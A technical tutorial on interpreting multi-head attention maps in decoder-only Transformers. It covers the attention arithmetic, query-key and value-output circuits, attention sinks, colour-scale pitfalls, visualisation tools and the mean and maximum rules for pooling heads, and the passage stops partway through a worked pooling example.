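# Reading multi-head attention patterns in causal Transformers

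## Attention heads and attention maps in a decoder-only model

A language model contains hundreds or thousands of small units called attention heads. As the model processes a text, each head computes an attention map, a table of numbers that records how much each token (a word or a fragment of a word) draws on each of the tokens before it. Researchers usually draw this table as a heat map, with brighter cells for larger numbers, and read it as an explanation of the model's output. For example, if a head draws heavily on "France" when the model answers "Paris", they may infer that "France" is the reason for the answer. Whether that inference is correct depends on what the numbers represent and what the head does after computing them.

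The models discussed here are decoder-only Transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first Transformer, a translation model with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation one token at a time. Later language models such as GPT-3 dropped the encoder and use only a decoder, which predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

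### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and it sometimes splits within a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when it follows a space but otherwise two, "R" and "alph". Each row and column of an attention map corresponds to a token, so a word can occupy several of them.

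The model looks up an embedding vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made of several heads that work in parallel, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Only the attention part moves information from one position to another.

Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and each layer reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding its output. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The stream is 512 numbers wide in the original Transformer and 6,656 in Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters that Meta described in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026).

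Earlier heads have moved information between positions, so the vector at the position of "France" in layer 30 is no longer just about "France". Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the residual stream's space at a position often holds information about other tokens. A map's column labels therefore name positions, and in deeper layers they are only a rough guide to content.

### One head, step by step

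Write x[t] for the residual stream at position t. A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and it uses the first three to make three shorter vectors at every position:

q[t] = W_Q x[t] (the query), k[t] = W_K x[t] (the key), v[t] = W_V x[t] (the value)

A head uses queries and keys only for matching, while values carry the content it moves. The head scores how strongly position t should draw on position s by taking the dot product of the query at t with the key at s and dividing it by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because dot products tend to grow with d, and they suspected that large scores would stall training by making the gradients tiny. If the entries of both vectors were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. With d = 128, typical scores would then be around 11 in size without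 the division, large enough to make the next step close to all-or-nothing.

The head then applies a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever s is later than t, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask it could copy each answer from the position to the right.

The softmax then turns each row of scores into shares. For s ≤ t the attention weight is

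A[t,s] = exp(q[t]·k[s] / √d) / Σ exp(q[t]·k[j] / √d), with the sum over j = 1, …, t

and for s > t it is 0. Each row adds up to 1. The weights in a row therefore compete: a token can gain weight only if others lose it, and a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its weight somewhere (in trained models often on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink). The table of all the A[t,s] is the attention map, with query positions as rows and key positions as columns.

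The head still has to produce an output. It averages the value vectors with the attention weights, and the fourth matrix brings the result back to the width of the residual stream:

r[t] = Σ A[t,s] v[s], with the sum over s = 1, …, t

h[t] = W_O r[t]

This h[t] is the head output. The attention part of the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the stream, so x[t] becomes x[t] + h₁[t] + h₂[t] + … + h_n[t] for a layer with n heads. Vaswani and colleagues described this step as joining the vectors r[t] of all the heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, gives exactly the same sum. Writing it as a sum makes each head's contribution a well-defined vector that researchers can inspect or remove.

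Some current models modify the standard attention computation. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models normalise queries and keys before the dot product, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Muse Glimmer uses gated attention, which *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes as a gate that scales each head's output before the layer combines the heads. Normalising changes the attention scores, so its effect is visible in the map. The gate acts after the attention weights are applied, so a head can have a sharp map on a text even when its gate is close to zero and it contributes almost nothing to the layer's output.

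### A three-token example

For example, a head with d = 4, so that √d is 2, might process the text "The cat sat" with the query (2, 0, 2, 0) at "sat" and the keys (0, 1, 0, 1) at "The", (1, 0, 1, 0) at "cat" and (1, 0, 0, 0) at "sat". The dot products are 0, 4 and 2, and dividing them by √d gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The table adds invented scores for the other two rows.

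| Query position | Scores for The, cat, sat | Scores after the mask | Attention weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 1, 2, 0 | 1, −∞, −∞ | 1.00, 0, 0 |
| cat | 1, 0, 3 | 1, 0, −∞ | 0.73, 0.27, 0 |
| sat | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |

The last column, read downwards, is the attention map. The first row would be the same whatever the scores were, because "The" can attend only to itself. The mask changes the second row, where "sat" would otherwise have taken 84% of the weight.

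Now let the value vectors be (10, 0) for "The", (0, 1) for "cat" and (0, 2) for "sat". (Values can have a different length from keys.) At the position of "sat" the weighted sum is

0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (0, 2) = (0.90, 1.15)

Suppose the residual stream is four numbers wide, and W_O copies the head's two numbers into the first two places, puts the first minus the second in the third, and leaves the fourth at zero. The head output is then (0.90, 1.15, −0.25, 0), which the layer adds to the stream at "sat".

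"cat" has the largest weight in the last row of the map, but "The" contributes the longer vector to the weighted sum (0.90 against 0.67) because its value vector is ten times as long. If W_O ignored the second number, "cat" would contribute nothing, but the map would look the same.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

The example reflects how the four matrices of any head fall into two pairs, a division central to Elhage and colleagues' framework. W_Q and W_K affect the output only through the scores. Together they form the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O act only on the content, one position at a time, through their product W_O W_V. They form the value-output circuit (called the output-value or OV circuit in the original), which determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to. An attention map shows the result of the query-key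 circuit and contains no information about the value-output circuit.

A small error that they found in one-layer models illustrates the separation between where a head attends and what it writes. A head that attends to "keep" can raise the probability of "mind" after "in", for "keep in mind", and of "bay" after "at", for "keep at bay". But what the head writes when it attends to "keep" does not depend on the token it writes to, so it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Its attention map would show "in" and "at" both attending to "keep", but would not show the two wrong continuations.

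An attention map does not show whether a head adds information or removes it. Elhage and colleagues noticed some heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose value-output matrix has large negative eigenvalues, meaning that it reverses the sign of certain vectors. They take this as a hint that such heads erase what earlier layers wrote. On a map, such a head appears as a bright diagonal, much like a head that copies the current token.

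The query-key and value-output circuits can be separated only to a limited extent. Elhage and colleagues propose, as a thought experiment, running the model once to record every attention map and then again with those maps held fixed. In their models, which had at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, which makes it far easier to analyse. This linearity does not hold in an ordinary model. The circuits also interact across layers. Heads in layer 10 compute their queries and keys from a stream that includes the output of heads in layer 3, so the value-output circuit of one head helps to shape the maps of heads in later layers.

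In some recent designs, the QK and OV circuits also overlap within a single head. In most sizes of Gemma 4, certain layers reuse the keys as values to save memory. W_K then belongs to both circuits, so changing it to alter the content a head moves also alters where the head attends. The attention map still leaves out W_O, which performs the last step in computing what the head writes.

### Query heads that share keys and values

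In the original design, every head has its own keys and values. This slows text generation because, for each new token, the hardware has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens for every head in every layer. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed grouped-query attention, which divides a layer's query heads into groups and has the heads in each group share one set of keys and values. The number of groups can range from one per head, which is ordinary multi-head attention, to one for the whole layer, which is multi-query attention, an older method that reduces loading the most.

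"GQA: Training Generalized Multi-Query Transformer Models from Multi-Head Checkpoints" compares multi-head, multi-query and grouped-query attention in a large version of T5, an encoder-decoder model, on summarisation, translation and question answering. Multi-head attention took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average. Multi-query attention took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. Grouped-query attention with eight groups took 0.28 seconds, less than a fifth of the multi-head time, and scored 47.1.

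Muse Glimmer has 32 query heads per layer but only 2 sets of keys and values, so 16 heads share each set. The formulas above still hold, with k and v now shared within each group. Each head has its own queries and its own block of the output matrix. Because each head has its own queries, it also produces its own attention map, even though its group shares the same keys. Each layer therefore has 32 maps, one per query head, rather than the 2 that the number of key-value heads in the model's specification might suggest.

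### How many maps one prompt yields

Muse Glimmer has 52 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,664 attention maps for every prompt. The original Transformer's decoder had 6 layers with 8 heads each, which produced 48 self-attention maps. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives specifications for larger open models, which produce more.

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Maps per prompt |
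| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 | 32 | 1,280 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 | 32 | 1,664 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 64 | 40 | 2,560 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 |
| Mistral-Large-2407 | 88 | 96 | 8,448 |

Attention maps in the same model can cover different spans of text. Many models mix global layers, which can attend to the whole context, with local layers, which attend only to a window of recent tokens (2,048 in Muse Glimmer). On a prompt longer than the window, a local head's map is zero outside a band along the diagonal, even if the earlier text is relevant.

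Other models have layers that yield no ordinary attention map. Linear-attention layers compress past tokens into a running state of fixed size, and Tan and colleagues note that individual past tokens can no longer be retrieved directly. The Qwen3.5 models use three such layers for every layer of softmax attention, so only 15 of the 60 layers in the largest one listed in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) produce ordinary maps. Mixed designs are now common. Of the 27 releases from 2026 that Tan and colleagues could classify, 17 combine different mechanisms, though this count includes mixtures of local and global attention as well as designs with a running state. For a model with running-state layers, even a complete set of attention maps can leave out most of the layers that move information between tokens.

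Even a modest prompt produces too many attention weights to inspect individually. With 1,000 tokens, each map has 500,500 cells on or below the diagonal, and the 1,664 maps of Muse Glimmer together hold about 833 million weights. Pooling can reduce this number by merging many maps into one, for example by taking the mean or maximum of each cell across maps. To rank associations in 1,024 recorded responses, *AnchorCredit* (2026) averaged attention across layers of Gemma 4 E4B, a small model with 42 layers. In one setting, it averaged across the seven global layers.

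The alternative is to pick a few heads whose maps seem to make sense. This practice dates back to the paper that introduced the Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues printed maps of individual heads in the appendix, remarked that heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", and suggested that attention could also make models more interpretable. They gave only a few examples and did not test how removing one of those heads affected translation.

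An ablation is the removal of a token, a head or another part of the model to measure its effect. For instance, an experimenter may replace a head's output with zeros, run the model again on the same text and compare the two results. The influence of a token or component is how much the output changes when it is removed or altered. Researchers often measure this as a change in the probability of the next token. An attention weight is at best indirect evidence of influence.

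## What the causal mask, the first token and the colour scale do to a map

Some of what a reader sees in an attention map would appear for any text. The causal mask brightens the early columns. Trained models put much of their attention weight on the first token, whatever it is. The colour scale determines which of the remaining differences are visible.

### Why early columns look important

Suppose that in one head, every token divides its weight evenly among the tokens it can attend to. On a text of four tokens, this head produces the following map.

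| Query position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Column average | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Researchers often average the columns of a map to measure how much attention each token receives. Here the first token scores more than eight times as high as the last, although the head attends equally to all the tokens available to it. Part of the gap arises because all four query positions can attend to token 1, but only one can attend to token 4. The rest arises because the rows near the top divide the same total of 1 among fewer tokens. The gap widens as the sequence gets longer. With 1,000 tokens and perfectly even attention, the average of the first column is about 11 times that of the 500th and about 7,500 times that of the last.

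Some measures correct for part of this. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) divides a column's total by the number of query positions that can attend to the token, rather than by the length of the text. In the four-token case this gives 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25, so earlier tokens still score higher. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) leaves out the first row, because the first token can attend only to itself. That lowers the first column's score to 0.36, which is still above an even share for most rows.

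A full correction compares each weight with the uniform value 1/t, the weight that a token at position t would give to every visible token if it attended evenly. The ratio is t × A[t,s]. It equals 1 in every visible cell of the four-token map, and in any row a ratio of 3 means three times an even share. In a local layer with a window of w tokens, the uniform value stays at 1/w once t exceeds w. The ratio cannot exceed 2 in the second row but can reach 1,000 in the thousandth, so a few sharp late rows can dominate an average of ratios. Subtracting 1/t from each weight avoids this, and even attention then gives every column an average of 0.

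The choice of baseline affects published comparisons too. Rizwan and colleagues measure the average weight on the first token and write that a model attending evenly would score close to 1/T on a text of T tokens. At T = 160, a measured value of 0.5 would be about 80 times that baseline. But under the causal mask, evenly spread rows give the first token 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/160, which average 0.029. A value of 0.5 is about 17 times that average, which is still a large concentration, but the 1/T baseline makes it look nearly five times larger.

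### How large attention sinks are

In real maps the first column is usually much brighter than the mask alone can explain, because the first token is an attention sink. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, but *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the pattern back to 2019, when other researchers called it "null attention" or a "no-op".

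Readers can easily mistake a sink for a response to the text. In *AttViz*, Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues (2020) presented an online attention viewer and tried it on a news classifier built from BERT, an encoder model without a causal mask. They noticed that the first token stood out in most documents. They suggested that a content word in first place might already carry much of the sentence's meaning, or that the pattern might be a bias left over from pre-training.

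Gu and colleagues tested how much attention sinks in decoder-only models depend on the text. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average weight above 0.3 on texts of 64 tokens, where evenly spread attention would give 0.07. They then replaced the natural text with either random tokens or a single random token repeated 64 times.

| Share of heads with a sink | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
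| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most of the sinks remain when the tokens are random, so meaning is unlikely to be their cause. The zeros in the last column result from how the models encode position. Mistral and Llama encode only the relative positions of tokens, and Gu and colleagues prove that, with this kind of encoding, identical tokens have identical vectors in every layer. No single token can therefore be the sink. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, which keeps the first token distinct.

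Barbero and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.8 on 170 prompts and found a sink in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the share of attention weight rather than the share of heads. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer.

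The sink can also fall outside the first column. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists full stops and newlines as other common sinks. When Gu and colleagues trained small models on texts whose first two tokens were random, the sink moved to the second token. A researcher who routinely deletes column 1 may therefore leave a sink in the map.

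### Why models form sinks

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that, under the causal mask, every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. Most models also begin each text with the same special marker. Its vectors are then the same in every text, so training can shape them for a purpose unrelated to content.

In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the key of the first token points in nearly the same direction as the queries of most other tokens, which gives it high attention scores. The first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that puts most of its weight on the first token adds little to the residual stream.

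This is the basis of the no-op explanation, in which a sink lets a head do almost nothing when its usual pattern is absent. Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text marker. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the apostrophe's is the longest and the marker's is the shortest. On a text without apostrophes, this head's map would be one bright column, meaning that the head is idle.

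To test whether sinks come from the softmax's fixed row total, Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters with different attention formulas. With the softmax, 18.2% of heads had a sink. With a sigmoid, which computes each weight from its own score alone, 0.4% did. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their row total, the share rose to 30.2%. In models with 1 billion parameters, replacing the softmax with the unnormalised sigmoid also cut the share, from 45.1% to 2.5%, and raised the validation loss only from 3.07 to 3.10.

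Another variant kept the softmax but gave each head an extra trainable key with a value vector of zero. A sink appeared on the extra key in 73.3% of heads and on the first token in none. Because the zero vector adds nothing to the output, a sink can work without carrying information.

The row constraint alone does not produce sinks, though. In the same study, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and models trained on too little data had none. Rizwan and colleagues removed almost all of the sink from a softmax model by changing only its training objective. This shows that a softmax can operate without a sink, but their models had about a million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

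Barbero and colleagues propose that heads attending to a sink benefit the whole model because they mix less information between tokens. After many layers of mixing, the vectors at different positions can become too similar to be useful. They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to the vectors of other tokens. When they left out the beginning-of-text marker, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother.

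The comparison is confounded because some of the extra spread in Gemma could come from giving the model an input unlike its training data. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always first, removing it from the input raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Their training experiments avoid that problem. Among models of about 120 million parameters, those trained on contexts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer contexts formed many, as the mixing account predicts. It also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. The Llama 3.1 figures fit, but Gu and colleagues saw a clear increase with size in only one of the five model families they compared. (Their lower threshold of 0.3 left little room for an increase in models where nearly every head already passed it.)

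These explanations are compatible. The row constraint creates unused weight, the sink's short value vectors make that weight harmless, and less mixing may be one reason why training produces this arrangement. Researchers disagree more about whether the sink carries information. Su and colleagues describe work in which sink tokens add nearly the same vector at every position and for every input, so they act as a constant bias. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes structured, global information that shapes the output. A bright first column is weak evidence about the text, but it does not prove that the first token has no influence, because even a constant vector can affect the output.

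### Models with gates or learned sinks

Several recent models give heads another way to contribute almost nothing. In gated attention, a gate near zero suppresses a head's output wherever its attention falls. When Qiu and colleagues trained their 15-billion-parameter model with such gates, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and from 83% to 4% in the layer with the strong sink. But Rizwan and colleagues recount that a gate shared by all heads left the share at 30.1%, and in their own million-parameter models, gating had little effect.

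Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 among the models with gated attention. Kimi K3 combines gates with linear attention, and only 24 of its 93 layers produce ordinary attention maps.

In an ungated model, a bright first column often marks an idle head. Gates make that column darker, and an idle head's weight may then lie on ordinary words, so a reader needs the gate values next to the map to recognise that the head is idle.

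OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned sink instead. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes the mechanism: each head has one trained number b, which competes in the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token. The model then discards that token's share and does not rescale the rest. The weights become

A[t,s] = exp(q[t]·k[s] / √d) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(q[t]·k[j] / √d)), with the sum over j = 1, …, t

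In the three-token example from the previous section, the exponentials in the row of "sat" were 1, 7.39 and 2.72. A learned sink with b = 3 adds 20.09 to their total of 11.11. The weights fall from 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.03, 0.24 and 0.09, and the row now sums to 0.36. The missing 0.64 is the sink's share, and it shows how inactive the head is. Software that rescales every row to 1 would restore the old weights and hide the sink's share.

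*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) uses the same design in a model that mixes global and sliding-window layers. In a sliding-window layer, the first token soon falls outside the window. Gu and colleagues found that the oldest token in the window does not usually take over as a sink, so a learned term provides one that the head would otherwise lack. The MiMo report attributes a large improvement in such mixed models to learned sinks, with which they matched or surpassed versions that used global attention in every layer.

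A learned sink does not always replace the first-token sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of the gpt-oss design in which the learned term absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the term out of its final model. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows first-token sinks in gpt-oss 20B. Their strength rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because the model alternates full-attention layers with windowed ones that often cannot reach the first token. The proposed explanation for why these sinks remain is that the learned sink has no value vector, so the model may still use the first token to add a constant bias.

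This seems to conflict with the experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which an extra key with a value of zero removed the first-token sink entirely. One difference that could matter is that an extra key gives a different score for each query, whereas b is the same at every position.

### A sink that looked like an effect of distance

Sinks can also distort an average in which the first token has no column of its own. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured how attention falls with distance. They sampled 30 query positions in each text, took the weight each gave to the token d positions back, and averaged it over all heads and layers. The average fell steeply until about 40 or 50 tokens back, levelled off, and then jumped at exactly 100 tokens back. The table gives the averages. Those for Llama and OPT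 at distance 100 are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Average weight | 5 tokens back | 95 tokens back | 100 tokens back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.018 | 0.0017 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.040 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.011 | 0.0022 | 0.029 |

In Dangal and Shakya's measurements, Llama 3.2 1B appeared to attend nearly four times as strongly to a token 100 positions back as to one 5 positions back. They traced the jump to their sampling, in which the target at distance 100 coincided with the first token of the text, and excluded that distance from the analysis. A small overlap is enough to cause such a jump. If the first token receives a weight of 0.5 and other distant tokens receive 0.0014, the average reaches 0.04 when 8% of the samples land on the first token.

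They also acknowledge that part of the ordinary decline is arithmetic, since the softmax spreads a fixed total over a growing context. But one of their comparisons uses the wrong baseline. They compare the average weights at distance 80, which range from 0.0011 to 0.0021, with a uniform value of 1/80, or 0.0125. A query with a token 80 positions behind it can attend to at least 81 tokens, and up to 512 in their texts. The uniform value for a query at position 512 is 0.0020, so the measured weights could be much closer to uniform than the comparison suggests.

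### Colour scales and thresholds

Suppose a token late in a text gives 0.80 of its attention to the first token, 0.01 to a relevant name and 0.19 to 998 other tokens combined. The name receives about 50 times as much as a typical other token. On a linear colour scale from 0 to 1, the name's cell has 1% of full brightness and looks empty. On a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1, the name's cell has 50% of full brightness and a typical other token's has 7%. The logarithmic scale makes the name visible, but it also makes a weight of 0.01 look half as strong as a weight of 1.

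The logarithm of an attention weight equals the score before the softmax minus a constant for the row, so a logarithmic map closely resembles a map of raw scores. Some well-known pictures show raw scores, including the maps of Llama 2 7B that Su and colleagues reprint from Xiao and colleagues. Those maps plot average scores, so their brightness does not represent a share of attention.

Another common choice is to scale each head's colours by its own largest weight to make faint maps readable. In ordinary causal attention the top left cell is always 1, so this scaling has no effect until someone removes the first row or column. It can then mislead, because a head whose largest remaining weight is 0.02 looks as strong as one whose largest is 0.90. A shared scale keeps the heads comparable but leaves many of them dark.

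If a head spreads its attention evenly, each visible cell in row t has a weight of 1/t. A cut-off of 0.1 then shows every visible cell in the first nine rows and nothing below them, which looks like a cluster of strong links at the start of the text. With this cut-off, no row can ever show more than ten cells, so a token that attends a little to each of 50 others appears to attend to none. A cut-off at some multiple of 1/t removes the false cluster.

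### Deleting the first token

Researchers often delete the first column to make the rest of the map easier to see. If a row has weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, deletion leaves 0.15 and 0.05. Some then renormalise by dividing by the remaining total, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. A second head with weights of 0, 0.75 and 0.25 would end up with the same row, although it gives those two tokens five times as much weight. Renormalising is reasonable for finding which of the remaining tokens a head attends to most, but it removes the information about how active the head is, which will also be missing from any pooled map made afterwards.

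Removing the first token from the input makes the model compute new maps. When Barbero and colleagues removed the beginning-of-text marker from the input of small models trained with it always in first place, the share of heads with a sink dropped from 90.8% to 0.05%, and the predictions became much worse. In models trained without a fixed marker, the first ordinary token served as the sink instead. Maps of the same sentence can therefore differ sharply depending on whether the software added the marker.

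### Word pieces and long contexts

One can merge the pieces of a word into one row and column by adding up their columns, since the attention to a word is the total over its pieces, and averaging their rows. Every merged row then still sums to 1. But under uniform attention, a word of four pieces gets four times the share of a single-token word, so rare names and long technical terms look important because they have more pieces, not because of anything the head does. Averaging the columns removes that advantage, but the rows no longer sum to 1, and a word appears to receive little attention if the head attends to only one of its pieces.

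Long texts force another kind of merging. A map of 10,000 tokens drawn 1,000 pixels wide has 100 cells in each pixel. If the software averages them, a single weight of 0.90 among zeros appears as 0.009 and is too faint to see. If it takes the maximum, the weight survives, but a pixel with one strong cell looks the same as a pixel with a hundred. If it draws only every tenth row and column, it drops nine out of ten columns, including the sink unless the sampling starts at the first token.

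### What the main viewers show

BertViz, which Jesse Vig released in 2019, draws the text twice and connects the copies with lines whose strength represents the attention weight and whose colour identifies the head. Škrlj and colleagues describe two further views. The model view shows small versions of these diagrams for all layers and heads, which makes repeated patterns such as a sink easy to spot. The neuron view breaks a weight down into the products of query and key entries, their sum and the softmax. These views show where a head attends but leave out the value vectors, so a thick line to a sink looks the same as one to a token that changes the output.

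The AttViz viewer plots only the diagonal of each map, the weight that each token gives to itself, along with its mean, maximum and spread across heads. Škrlj and colleagues built the tool around BERT classifiers and suggest that this weight may reflect how relevant a token is. The same plot would be misleading for a decoder-only model, because under the causal mask the first token's weight on itself is always 1, and a later token at position t would give itself a weight of 1/t if its attention were uniform.

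exBERT also connects tokens with lines, but it combines the heads that a user selects and can hide special tokens. It adds a search through an annotated collection of texts for tokens in similar contexts. Combining heads makes the picture simpler, though it no longer shows which head a line came from, and hiding the special tokens also hides how much weight went to them.

AttentionViz plots a head's queries and keys from many texts as points in a shared space, where a query lies near the keys it tends to match. This can show that a head matches by position or by topic, which is hard to see in the map of a single text. But an attention weight also depends on the other tokens in the row, which closeness in the plot does not show. Reducing the vectors to two or three dimensions also distorts some distances.

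CircuitsVis is a notebook library that draws a heat map for each head and lets the user inspect individual tokens. It plots whatever numbers the researcher supplies, so if earlier code deleted the first column or renormalised the rows, the heat map does not indicate the change.

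## Combining heads and layers by mean, maximum and rollout

A picture of "the model's attention" usually combines the maps of many heads, and the method of combining them can determine which token looks important. If one head has a strong link between two tokens, taking the mean can make that link almost invisible, while taking the maximum can make it look as if the whole model relied on it.

### The pooling rules

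Write A_h[t,s] for the weight that query position t gives to key position s in head h, and H for the number of heads. The simplest rules treat each cell separately:

mean[t,s] = (1/H) Σ A_h[t,s], with the sum over h = 1, …, H

max[t,s] = the largest of A₁[t,s], …, A_H[t,s]

min[t,s] = the smallest of A₁[t,s], …, A_H[t,s]

The minimum is large only where every head attends strongly to the same token, so most of a minimum-pooled map is dark.

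Entropy-weighted pooling gives more say to heads that concentrate their attention. The entropy of a row measures how widely it spreads its weight:

E_h[t] = −Σ A_h[t,s] log A_h[t,s], with the sum over s = 1, …, t

It is 0 when one token receives everything and log t when all t visible tokens receive equal shares. A simple choice is to give head h a score of 1 − E_h[t] / log t, divide the scores by their total to get weights w_h[t], and take

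pooled[t,s] = Σ w_h[t] A_h[t,s], with the sum over h = 1, …, H

Liu (2026), in *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback*, used entropy weights when training text classifiers and got higher accuracy than with the plain mean. But improving accuracy is a different goal from explaining an output, and low-entropy heads are not always influential. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a Transformer for tabular data and found two heads in the first layer with nearly the same low entropy. Ablating one had the largest effect in the experiment, while ablating the other had almost none.

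The AttViz viewer also offers an aggregate called entropy, which measures how varied the heads' values are at one token. The formula from Škrlj and colleagues depends on how often each exact value occurs among the heads. Exact ties are rare, so nearly every token will get the same score unless the software rounds the weights first.

Thresholded pooling keeps only the weights that stand out within their own head. With μ_h and σ_h for the mean and standard deviation of the values in head h's map, and K for a number that the researcher chooses,

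keep_h[t,s] = 1 if A_h[t,s] ≥ μ_h + K σ_h, and 0 otherwise

The pooled map is then a sum or average of these zeros and ones. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) applied this rule to image classifiers after multiplying each head's maps through the layers. They weighted each head by the largest value in its map, so that heads with strong responses would count for more. In a decoder-only model that weighting would have no effect, because the first token attends only to itself, so the largest value is 1 in every head. The zeros above the diagonal would also lower μ_h, and the early rows would pass the threshold easily because their weights are large when few tokens are visible.

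### What the mean and maximum preserve

Each row of a mean-pooled map sums to 1 because it is the average of rows that each sum to 1, so a cell is the share of the heads' combined attention that goes to one token. It is also the expected weight from a head picked at random.

Each row of the maximum sums to at least 1, because every cell is at least as large as the same cell in head 1, whose row sums to 1. It sums to at most H, the number of heads, because each maximum is no larger than the sum of that cell over all heads, and those sums add up to H. It also cannot exceed t, the number of visible tokens, because no cell exceeds 1. With 32 heads, row 10 can sum to at most 10 and row 500 to at most 32. The total is 1 when all heads agree and 32 when each head puts all its attention on a different token, so it reflects how much the heads disagree as well as how much they attend.

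Dividing each row of the maximum by its total makes the rows sum to 1 again, but scales them by different amounts. A weight of 0.90 stays at 0.90 in a row that sums to 1 and shrinks to 0.03 in a row that sums to 32.

In every cell,

mean ≤ max ≤ H × mean

The maximum over H heads lies between the mean and H times the mean, because an average cannot exceed its largest term and the largest term cannot exceed the sum. For example, a mean of 0.03 over 32 heads could come from 32 heads that each give the token 0.03, or from one head that gives it 0.96 and 31 that give it 0. Over the 1,664 maps of Muse Glimmer, a mean of 0.001 is compatible with any maximum from 0.001 to 1.

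Averaging can also make attention look broader than it is. If each of 32 heads puts all its weight on a different token, the mean gives each of these tokens 1/32, the same as a single head that spreads its attention evenly over them. The entropy of an averaged row is never lower than the average entropy of the individual rows, and with H heads the difference can be as large as log H. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) measured both quantities in an image model trained to make its heads specialise. The average entropy per head was lower than in the original DINOv2 model, but the entropy of the head-averaged attention was high, so the averaged map did not show the specialisation.

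### One strong head among 32

Suppose we want to know what the last token attends to in a layer with 32 heads. One head puts 0.9 of its attention weight on token X and 0.1 on token Y. Each of the other 31 puts 0.9 on the first token, which serves as a sink, and 0.1 on Y.

| Weight on | X | Y | Sink | Row total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Each of the other 31 heads | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
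| Mean | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
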